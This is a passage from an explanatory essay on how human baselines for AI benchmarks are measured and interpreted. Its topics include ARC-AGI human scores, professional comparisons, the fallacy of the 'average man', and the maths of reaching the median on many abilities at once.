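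The same selection probably makes the 66 and 75 per cent figures slightly too high, as it probably did with the original experts' score on GPQA Diamond. The two figures differ because one is an average over puzzles and the other is an average over attempts, which gives more weight to puzzles that more people tried. Both methods are valid, but they can give quite different results. If two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten try a harder one and five solve it, the success rates for the two puzzles are 100 and 50 per cent, which average 75 per cent. But only seven of the 12 attempts succeeded, which is 58 per cent.

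The 62 per cent is lower because it includes puzzles that were too hard to keep. ARC Prize did not say which puzzles its 60 per cent covered. That figure may be an early version of the 62 per cent, since the last of the test sessions took place after the launch.

The lowest figure comes from a blog post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Its author read from a chart that an average of about 4.8 people had solved each puzzle in the hidden set used to rank AI systems. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a web summary of the technical report, about nine or ten people attempted each puzzle on average. Dividing 4.8 by nine or ten gives a success rate of 53 or 48 per cent, respectively.

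That estimate depends heavily on how many people tried each puzzle. The current technical report gives a range of two to ten. If an average of eight people tried each hidden puzzle, the success rate was 60 per cent, and if the average was seven, it was 69 per cent. *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, ARC Prize's download page for the puzzles, gives an average human score of 66 per cent on the public evaluation set. Chollet and colleagues matched the public and hidden sets so that human accuracy on the two differed by no more than one percentage point. If both statements are right, the average on the hidden set was also about two thirds, and the estimate of 53 per cent is too low.

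The choice among these averages soon stopped mattering for comparisons with AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent on its own in late 2025, and 54 per cent with software from the company Poetiq that made it check and improve its answers. The second score was above the lowest estimate. A few months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported 84.6 per cent, which was above all the averages, and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 per cent in July 2026. Anyone who used 100 per cent as the human score could still say that AI was below human level.

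### A reason to skip the hard puzzles

The ARC-AGI-2 participants were much better paid than the Mechanical Turk workers. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle they solved. But because the sessions had a fixed length, this bonus rewarded people for moving on quickly from difficult puzzles, according to the blog post on the human baseline.

Suppose a participant meets a puzzle that would take ten more minutes and thinks the chance of solving it is 50 per cent. Continuing would earn $2.50 on average. The median time spent on a test grid was 2.3 minutes, so the participant could try about four others in that time. At the overall success rate of 62 per cent, those would earn about $12. Anyone trying to earn as much as possible would skip the hard puzzle.

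Skipping also lowered the human score, because Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. They report that most participants worked through the puzzles in order, as instructed, and only sometimes went back to one they had failed. That doesn't show how long people persisted before moving on.

Judging by their times, ARC-AGI-2 participants may have hurried. They took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete a puzzle, while the Mechanical Turk workers, who had no time limit on individual puzzles, spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the older, easier ones. The workers spent some of that extra time describing their solutions in writing, and they may also have worked more slowly at home. The conditions differed too much for the scores of 60 and 64 per cent to show that the two tests were about equally hard.

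Another possible reason for the low scores, according to the blog post, is that some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. ARC Prize allows two attempts partly because some puzzles are ambiguous. If a puzzle has three equally good answers and the key accepts only one, even a perfect reasoner with two attempts would fail a third of the time. AI systems later scored 85 and 90 per cent, which suggests that most puzzles are not this ambiguous.

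### Tools

People and AI systems often have different tools as well as different amounts of time. For ARC-AGI-3, a later version made up of small games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. In one of ARC Prize's set-ups, the AI model could write and run its own programs. Even without this ability, its best score was 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on how the testing software preserved its earlier reasoning.

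Whether people should have a tool during a test depends on whether using it is part of the ability being measured. An accountant would normally be tested with a spreadsheet, but a calculator would defeat the purpose of a children's arithmetic test. This is harder to decide for AI systems, because a model's notes may serve the same function as the memory of a person working without paper.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what resources the human participants had and to report any differences between the human test and the AI test. It also asks them to justify their choice of statistic if the human score is neither a mean nor the same kind of statistic as the model's score. Those requirements would have made the ARC-AGI figures much easier to interpret. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 of the 101 reports on image benchmarks gave a human score without even giving the number of people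 tested.

### Doctors on Reddit and accountants on a deadline

Professional baselines have the same problems, and readers may notice them less because the participants are experts. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum. Evaluators rated 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, compared with 22 per cent of the doctors'. They rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the doctors'.

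Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, downloaded the answers and found that the doctors' averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. One doctor's whole reply was "This does not sound like cancer. I would advise stop googling." The doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, and nobody had asked them to write the fullest or kindest reply they could.

ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the study is now mainly useful as an example of a weak human baseline. It gives good evidence that evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers to those people were getting on Reddit, but little evidence about how ChatGPT compared with a doctor who has an appointment with the patient, can ask questions and is responsible for what happens next.

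*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks, hired 12 licensed accountants to complete four month-end exercises. The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and produce a table, all without AI. They scored about 37 per cent on average, with results ranging from 0 to about 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

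Mercor has a commercial interest in such tests. With only 12 participants, one unusually strong or weak person could move the average by several points. Barton calls the participants junior accountants, but they averaged about five and a half years of experience.

The exercises also left unusually little room for error. Their designers originally intended them to defeat AI models and included realistic requirements that were easy to miss. One overlooked number could make several later ones wrong and leave an accountant with a very low score. The designers expected a junior accountant to score only 30 per cent and a mid-level one 55 per cent. Unlike in a real job, the accountants had no colleagues to ask and did not know the company.

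Better conditions could not have put the accountants ahead of Claude Opus 5 on accuracy, because it had a perfect score, but they could have greatly reduced the gap and changed the date at which AI overtook people. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' 37 per cent average in spring 2025. If the accountants had averaged 80 per cent in their own offices, neither o3 nor GPT-5, which scored about 69 per cent, would have passed them.

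### What people did and what they could do

Psychologists distinguish between performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, and competence, what the person is able to do. A tired bookkeeper who adds a column wrongly still knows how to add. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A low score may come from the conditions of the test, so it doesn't prove that the test-taker lacks the ability.

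*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) similarly objects that most AI studies report accuracy and assume it is a good guide to competence. It compares people and AI models on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, and varies how it presents the puzzles to the models, how much reasoning they do and whether they can use Python.

LeGris and colleagues wrote that their average score shows how a typical Mechanical Turk worker does at a certain rate of pay, and that a different rate or more time pressure might have changed it. As a measure of human competence, they preferred the pooled score of 98.8 per cent, because it shows that people can in principle solve nearly all the puzzles.

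But the pooled score measures what people can solve collectively, which doesn't establish what the median individual can solve. If one worker in ten solves a puzzle, it is humanly possible, but the other nine might have needed more time and better pay, or might never have solved it. To find out, researchers would have to test the same kind of people again under better conditions and see how far the average rose. Neither of the large ARC-AGI studies did this, so how well the median human can do on these puzzles is unknown. The figure is probably above 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and below the early tester's 98 per cent.

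Low effort may also belong in the baseline, because workers get tired, hurry and lose interest, and employers pay for the work they actually get. Collins observes that benchmarks compare AI with actual people, whereas debates about replacing people often compare it with an ideal doctor who is skilled and kind to everyone. If patients would otherwise get two hurried sentences from a doctor, a careful answer from an AI system is an improvement, even if the doctor could have done better.

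That argument is right for decisions about who or what should do a job. A hospital considering an AI system for answering patients' messages should compare the system's replies with those its own doctors send on an ordinary working day. Similarly, if tired drivers cause accidents, comparing driverless cars only with alert drivers would understate the benefit of replacing human drivers.

It doesn't justify every careless baseline, though, because the effort people make in the test has to match the effort they would make on the job. A Mechanical Turk worker who gives up on a coloured grid when only 20 cents is at stake shows little about how an engineer behaves when a bridge design doesn't work. People may also do better at work than on a test. The accountants would normally have had colleagues, familiar files, time to check their results and a reputation to protect.

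Competence is the better standard for claims about what people or machines can do. A baseline from bored participants is weak evidence that AI now reasons better than most people, since most people might reason better if they had a reason to try. Tests can also understate what a machine can do. GPT-6 Astra would have seemed much less able at ARC-AGI-3 if ARC Prize had tested it only with the software that gave it 62.7 per cent.

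Competence also has the practical disadvantage that researchers can't observe it directly, as they can performance. They can always suppose that people would have done better with another hour or another $100, so without some limit, nobody could ever show that an AI system had passed the median human. One reasonable limit is the point at which more pay and more time stop improving the scores. Finding that point would cost more than running a quick online study, but the median would then not depend on how cheaply the researchers ran the test.

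## Why nobody is average at everything

Even if researchers tested the right people under ideal conditions, they could find the median person for only one ability at a time. The marking scheme hardly affects who that person is, as long as better work always earns a higher score. Suppose three people score 2, 3 and 10. Squaring every score gives 4, 9 and 100, and the same person is still in the middle. The mean, however, rises from 5 to nearly 38, not to 25, the square of 5. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who introduced the term "median", described this property of the median in 1843.

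Ranking people on ten abilities gives ten different rankings, probably with a different person in the middle of each. "The median human" could mean an imaginary person with the median score on every ability, or a real person whose total score is in the middle. The imaginary person may be unlike anyone alive, and the real person may be far from the median on most of the ten abilities.

### The average man

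In 1835, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet popularized the idea of an imaginary average person, whom he called *l'homme moyen*. According to *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (Jahoda, 2015), he took the idea from errors of measurement in astronomy. Astronomers who measure a star's position many times get slightly different results, and the mean is their best estimate of its position. Quetelet thought that people also differ because of many accidental causes, which cancel out in a large population and leave the mean as the effect of a constant cause.

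Jahoda reports that Quetelet first treated the average man as a fiction but later as a real human type. Quetelet considered him the most moral, intelligent and beautiful of people. The comparison with astronomy doesn't support the idea of a real average type, because measurements of a star's position are estimates of one true value, while people's heights aren't estimates of a true human height.

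Cournot objected that averages taken separately may not fit together. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and one with sides of 5, 12 and 13 are both right-angled. The averages of their sides are 4, 8 and 9. But 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81, so a triangle with these sides has no right angle. Its area is about 16, while the areas of the original triangles, 6 and 30, average 18.

Cournot thought the same was likely to happen with living things. Averaging each organ across many animals of a species could produce a set of organs that would not work together in one animal. He concluded that Quetelet's average man was impossible, or at least that nobody had given a reason to think him possible.

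### Ten measurements of 4,063 airmen

A US Air Force scientist later looked for the average man among real people. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, compared 4,063 flying personnel on ten body measurements that mattered for designing clothes. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which for height meant between about 174 and 178 cm. (The standard deviation measures how spread out a set of values is.) For most measurements, about a quarter of the men counted as average, though 42 per cent did for neck size.

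Daniels then removed everyone who was not average in height, then everyone remaining who was not average in chest size, and so on. The last column of this table shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated. It comes from taking the share of all 4,063 men who were average on each measurement and multiplying those shares together.

| Measurement added | Men still average on everything | Expected if unrelated |
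|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

More men passed each step than predicted in the last column, because someone with an average chest is more likely than others to have average hips. Even so, nobody was average on all ten measurements. Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of the two men who reached the final step, and only 62 were in the middle 40 per cent of the range for airmen.

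The result depends on how narrowly "average" is defined, and Daniels admitted that any definition is arbitrary. A popular retelling, *Lt Gilbert S Daniels and the Myth of Averages*, wrongly states that no pilot was within 15 per cent of the average on all ten measurements. Fifteen per cent of the average height is 26 cm, and judging by the spread of the ten measurements, most of the airmen would have passed that test. The mistake may come from Daniels's remark that his range took in roughly the middle 30 per cent of the men, or 15 per cent of them on either side of the middle.

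### Reaching the median on everything

Claims about AI usually use an easier condition than Daniels did, because a system only has to be at least as good as the median human, not close to the median. Half of all people meet this condition for any one ability, but far fewer meet it for ten abilities at once.

If the ten abilities were independent, so that people good at one were no more likely to be good at the others, the share of people at or above the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Real mental abilities are not independent, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do somewhat better than average on others.

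Suppose instead that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, halfway between no relationship (0) and a perfect one (1). The share is then exactly 1 in 11, for which there is a short proof. Give each person 11 random numbers, drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Ten of them, T₁ to T₁₀, are separate talents, and the other, H, is a handicap that lowers the person's score on everything. The score for ability i is

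Xᵢ = (Tᵢ − H) / √2

The handicap H accounts for half of the variation in each score, and all ten scores share it, so each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The median score is zero. A person reaches the median for an ability when their talent for it is at least as large as H, so they reach it for all ten when H is the smallest of the 11 numbers (the ten talents and H). Each of the 11 is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11. Any joint normal model with these correlations gives the same answer. With k abilities, the probability is 1/(k + 1).

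| Number of abilities | Share at or above every median, if independent | Share if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 1 in 21 |

The correlation of 0.5 is a round number chosen for the proof. If the real correlations are positive but smaller, the share of people who reach the median on all ten abilities is between 1 in 1,024 and 1 in 11. Either way, a system that reaches the human median on everything does something most people cannot.

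### Adding up the scores

A system that reaches the median only on average may be much less capable, because a high score in one place can make up for a failure in another. The total can also pick out a different "median human" from the one found task by task. Here are three people's scores out of 100:

| | Spelling | Arithmetic | Map reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 70 | 10 | 150 |
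| Ben | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Cleo | 50 | 50 | 65 | 165 |

Ben is in the middle on every task but has the highest total. Cleo has the middle total but isn't in the middle on any task. Ana is the best at two of the three tasks but has the lowest total.

An AI system that scored 100 for spelling, 65 for arithmetic and 0 for map reading would have the same total as Cleo, 165. It would be fair to report that the system matched the median human's total score, but it would be worse at reading maps than all three people.

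The totals also depend on how much each task counts. If map reading counts half as much as the others, Ben has 150 points, Ana 145 and Cleo 132.5, so Ana is in the middle. If it doesn't count at all, Ben is in the middle. Any of the three can therefore be the median human, depending on the weights.

Percentiles don't carry over from single abilities to totals either. Someone at the 84th percentile on each of ten abilities would be at about the 91st percentile for the total if every pair correlated at 0.5, and above the 99th if the abilities were independent. This person ranks higher on the total than on any single ability because few people are that good at everything.

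### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a cognitive profile, which scores each of ten faculties separately and gives no total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The *Levels of AGI* scale, by some of the same people, instead requires a given level on "most" tasks.

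To build a profile, researchers would give an AI system a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The profile would show what percentage of these people the system outperformed on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues chose educated adults because much of the knowledge people use in real life develops through schooling and matures only in adulthood.

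Their reason for keeping the scores separate is that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. A system that cannot plan, for example, would struggle with long projects however much it knew. They illustrate the idea with three hypothetical profiles, and the calculation for ten abilities shows how much each one means:

| Profile | What Burnell and colleagues conclude | Share of people whom the system matches on all ten faculties |
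|---|---|---|
| Below the median on at least one faculty | Significant weaknesses; likely to struggle in some real situations | Depends on the scores |
| Just above the median on all ten | Matches at least half the sample | About 1 in 1,024 if the faculties are independent; 1 in 11 if they correlate at 0.5 |
| 99th percentile on all ten | Matches almost anyone in the sample | At least 90 per cent |

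A system just above the median on every faculty outperforms half the sample on each one, but a different half each time. It does at least as well on everything only as people who are below or barely above the median on everything, and they are as rare as people above the median on everything. To do at least as well as half the sample on all ten faculties, a system at the same percentile on each would have to be at about the 93rd percentile if the faculties were independent, or the 86th if they correlated at 0.5.

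The 99th-percentile profile does support Burnell and colleagues' conclusion. If a system is at the 99th percentile on each of the ten faculties, at most 1 per cent of people beat it on any one faculty, so at most 10 per cent beat it on at least one.

The lowest profile is harder to defend as a sign of significant weakness. With correlations of 0.5, ten people in 11 are below the median on at least one faculty, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. A lower threshold, such as the bottom tenth, would better identify the failures that matter, but about 40 per cent of people would still fall below it on at least one faculty if the correlations were 0.5, and about 65 per cent if the faculties were independent.

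### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses both a profile of scores across ten domains and a total, with each domain worth 10 points. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

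These are the published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
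| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total of 57 measures progress on a fixed list of tasks, not the percentage of people it outperformed. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

Full marks would also require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. *A Definition of AGI* says the tested abilities are ones that well-educated people frequently have, and contrasts them with the combined skills of all such people. But an adult can have most of these abilities without having all of them. If 80 per cent of well-educated adults had mastered each domain, and the domains were independent, only about 11 per cent would have mastered all ten. The paper acknowledges that 100 per cent stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything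 on the test, with or without a degree.

Newer totals are hard to find. The *A Definition of AGI* website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the published scores in November 2026. Those scores are now too old to show what current AI can do. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) then checked the model against a long list of proposed tests. It found strong results in several areas, but nobody had directly evaluated the model in others.

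AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with what several can do together. A more capable internal OpenAI model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and GPT-6 Astra had formalised and checked it. Combining the best scores of different models into one profile would be like treating Ana's spelling and Cleo's map reading as the skills of one person.

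### Why a total can mislead

Researchers call AI ability "jagged" when it is high in some areas and surprisingly low in others. *A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing the whole profile because a total score can hide this unevenness. A system with 90 points but no long-term memory would have to relearn the details of a job each time it started work.

The paper also argues that an AI system's strengths can hide its weaknesses. For example, a model that cannot store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work, but this takes a lot of computation and becomes impractical over days or weeks. People also use notes to make up for poor memory, so a workaround is not always evidence of a missing ability. The weakness matters when the workaround fails on tasks that people can do.

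*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) recommends judging how close AI is to AGI by its weakest areas, since a system is arguably limited by its weakest part. Yet Khoja, who helped create the definition, based his forecast on the total score. He gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would publicly release a model with more than 95 points by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A model could pass that mark with just over half the points for long-term memory.

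*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the total as an arithmetic mean, which lets points in one domain make up for points missing in any other. A geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, would penalise weak areas more. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is also zero. If it had earned a single point there, its geometric mean would have been 49 out of 100, while its total would have risen only from 57 to 58.

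### What a profile leaves open

Publishing all ten scores leaves open how much each should count. *A Definition of AGI* weights them equally to encourage breadth, but concedes that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a system could earn 9 points for speed while having no long-term memory, and he doubts that such a system is generally intelligent.

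GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights decide the ranking when each side is better at something, as is usual when comparing an AI system with a person. For example, the AI system might know far more law, while the person might be able to remember last week's meeting. Their profiles show this difference, but which is better overall depends on what someone needs done.

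The list of abilities is just as much a matter of choice, and changing it also changes the weights. *A Definition of AGI* counts storing and retrieving memories as separate domains. If it had combined them into one domain with their average score, leaving nine equal domains, GPT-5's total would have been 61 instead of 57. The paper counts speed as a tenth of general intelligence, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also treat social cognition as a separate faculty, whereas *A Definition of AGI* includes understanding what someone else believes under reasoning, where it is worth 2 points.

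Even researchers who start from the same theory choose different lists of abilities. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keep five areas from CHC theory and score each as 0, 0.5 or 1. Both divide the areas into two groups, which *Structural Ranking* weights equally. *Structural Ranking* gives sensory and motor ability its own score, whereas *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills and touch. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten domains to crystallised intelligence (what a person has learned) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about what is new), and drops vision and hearing.

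CHC theory offers some protection against choosing abilities to suit a conclusion about AI, because psychologists developed it to explain differences between people. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that researchers make further choices when they adapt the tests to machines, weight the results and decide what counts as a pass, and that they should disclose those choices. Abilities that vary separately in people also may not be the right ones for describing a machine.

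The more abilities a list includes, the fewer people reach the median on all of them. In the model with correlations of 0.5, one person in 11 reaches the median on all ten abilities. If researchers split those ten into 80 narrower abilities with the same correlations, only one in 81 would. A claim that AI has passed the median human "at everything" therefore has no definite meaning without a list of abilities.

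Each score in a profile can also hide a failure, as a total can. GPT-5 earned its 4 points for memory retrieval from the 6 available for producing ideas and words fluently. It got none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Its 3 points for speed came from reading, writing and arithmetic, and it got none for the other seven kinds of speed, such as reaction time. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the results of tasks within a faculty. They suggest either simply aggregating them or using a statistical model that also accounts for each task's difficulty.

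It isn't always clear which ability a low score reflects, either. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual reasoning test when they read descriptions of the puzzles instead of looking at the pictures. Much of what seemed to be weak reasoning was therefore probably weak vision. A profile based only on the pictures would have recorded it as weak reasoning, and developers relying on that profile might have tried to improve reasoning instead of vision.

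An employer can set a minimum for each ability that a job requires and ignore the rest. A bookkeeper needs to do arithmetic, keep accurate records and remember clients, but doesn't need a sense of rhythm, which *A Definition of AGI* gives a point for. General intelligence has no job description, so whoever measures it has to decide which abilities count and the lowest acceptable score in each.

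## How much passing the median tells you

Even if researchers choose one ability and a suitable group of people and test everyone fairly, an AI system could pass the median score and still have shown very little, because the median person scores close to zero or close to full marks on tests of many abilities.

### Floors and ceilings

On some tasks, so many people score at the bottom that almost any skill beats the median. This is called a floor effect. Icelandic, for example, has roughly 400,000 speakers, or about one person in 20,000, so the median human knows none of it. A program that can only translate "já" as "yes" is better at Icelandic than the median human. Most people have also never learned the rules of Go, so a program that picks legal moves at random would probably play better than they do.

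Now imagine that 1,000 adults take a test of 20 integrals, a kind of calculus problem. Nine hundred of them never learned integration or have forgotten it, and they score zero. The other 100 score between 1 and 20. A program that scores zero is at the 0th percentile, because nobody scores below it. If its programmer adds one rule that lets it solve a single easy problem, it jumps to the 90th percentile. Solving the other 19 can raise it by at most ten more percentile points.

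Talented people can also get the lowest possible score if the test is hard enough. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

Because of ceiling effects, a system can match the median human's score on an easy test and still make mistakes far more often. Almost any adult can recognise a stop sign. Suppose that a typical person misses one in 10,000 and an AI system misses one in 1,000. On a test of 100 signs, the person gets full marks 99 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent of the time, so the system usually equals the median human's score of 100. But over a million signs, the person misses about 100 and the system about 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the system's error rate is below one in 10,000, testers would have to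 show it about 30,000 signs without seeing a mistake.

Some published human baselines are perfect scores. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection, the human score on VPCT, a test of simple physics in pictures, is 100 per cent. That score comes from three volunteers, too few to show how often people make rare mistakes.

The median separates people best on abilities that nearly everyone has to some extent but few have mastered, such as mental arithmetic. Even then, it doesn't show how much better the best people are than the median person. If three runners finish 100 metres in 10, 11 and 20 seconds, the median runner is one second behind the winner, but if they finish in 10, 19 and 20 seconds, the gap is nine seconds.

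### Is the human range narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks people greatly overestimate the distance between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one. On his diagram of intelligence, the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, far above a mouse or a chimpanzee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014).

The main argument for this view is that all human brains are built in nearly the same way, compared with the brains of other animals or other possible minds. If only a small change in design separates the village idiot from Einstein, engineers should need little extra work to get from one to the other. AI would then take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range but cross the rest of the range quickly. Passing the median would be an important warning, because AI would soon match the best humans.

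AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, looked at how long machines had taken to cross the human range in games:

| Game | Progress | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of about 1300 to the world champion's level, about 2800 | About 40 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | From challenging a respectable amateur in 1952 to beating the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994 | About 40 years |
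| Go | Most of the range from beginner to top professional | About 25 years |
| Jeopardy!, a quiz show | From the weaker champions' level to above the best champion's | 2 or 3 years |

For Jeopardy!, AI Impacts guessed that AI would have taken at least ten years to go from beginner to champion. Its chess figures come from a graph apparently drawn before 1993, so the last part of the graph was a forecast, which turned out to be roughly right.

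AI Impacts also found wide ranges among people. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. William Shockley reported in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. These researchers had all been good enough to get a laboratory job, so the range among all adults is presumably wider.

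Most of the evidence about machines comes from board games, and AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently. More recent results suggest that AI is crossing the range of human ability faster. On technical and scientific tests, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that AI passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. It forecasts that AI will pass the top performers in October 2027. Crossing the whole range would then have taken about five years, compared with 40 for chess.

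But the time AI takes to cross the human range depends on how fast it improves as well as on how wide the range is. Developers now spend far more on AI than chess programmers ever did, so AI could cross a range of the same width much sooner. The newer dates support Yudkowsky and Bostrom's prediction of a fast crossing without showing that their reason for it is right.

### Arguments about the human peak

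People have also debated the width of the human range on internet forums. Some argue that in mathematics, fiction, programming and music, even the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. One participant guessed that in chess, the gap between former world champion Magnus Carlsen and the median human is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a person of low ability.

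Others object to some of the examples. The median human could not have discovered general relativity, but neither could almost anyone else. People choose such achievements because they are at the limit of human ability, and some achievements would be at that limit even if people differed little in ability.

A second objection is that much of the difference in ability comes from training. The median human couldn't write a thousand years ago but can now, although human brains have hardly changed. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared people on abilities with natural units, such as running speed, and found that the best person in a thousand was often only two or three times as good as the worst. This supports the view that the range of human ability is narrow, at least for abilities that most people use.

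One argument against using the median person as a yardstick is genetic. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and a random change to a brain is much more likely to make it work worse than better. People would therefore fall short of the best a human brain can do by varying amounts, and the median person would fall well short. An AI system could pass the median early and still be years away from that best level.

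AI Impacts uses the same fact about mutations to argue instead that differences among people show little about how hard it is to improve a mind. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. So the similarity of human brains is weak evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly.

For skills such as chess, lack of practice probably explains more of the gap than mutations do, since most people never study the game seriously. Under either explanation, the median is a poor guide to the limits of human ability. It mostly reflects how many people learned the skill and how far they advanced in it.

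A small experiment from the 1960s, which came up in the same debates, shows how hard it is to say whether the gap between animals and people is wider than the gap among people. Animals and people had to learn to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials. Children aged four to six, the slowest group of people, needed 760, and the fastest people needed 138. The difference between the monkeys and the children (710 trials) is slightly larger than the difference between the children and the fastest people (622). But the children were only about twice as fast as the monkeys, while the fastest people were more than five times as fast as the children.

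### Percentiles are not distances

Percentiles can't settle the dispute, because they show only how people rank. Of the world's roughly 8 billion people, about 80 million are above the 99th percentile on any ability that can be finely ranked, and about 800,000 are above the 99.99th. A system that moves from the 99th percentile to the 99.99th gains less than one percentile point but overtakes about 79 million of the world's most able people. Once it has passed everyone, no further improvement can change its percentile. The world-population scales of Romero and colleagues spread out the top of the ranking, but they still measure ability by the number of people a system outperforms.

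Chess has a better scale, because the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how their games will go. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and the world champion at around 2800, and that 2,000-point difference gives the champion odds of about 100,000 to 1. A player rated 1800, halfway between them, would be favoured over the beginner by about 316 to 1, and the champion would be favoured over that player by the same odds.

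This works because chess players compete directly and winning is the aim of the game. Accountants and translators don't compete this way. Researchers have tried to build scales with units for other kinds of work by combining many tests or by measuring how long tasks take people.

### Human groups on Epoch's scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, on which average humans score 0.55 and domain experts 2.54, uses a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that is closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each AI model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

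score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results, including those of the human groups.

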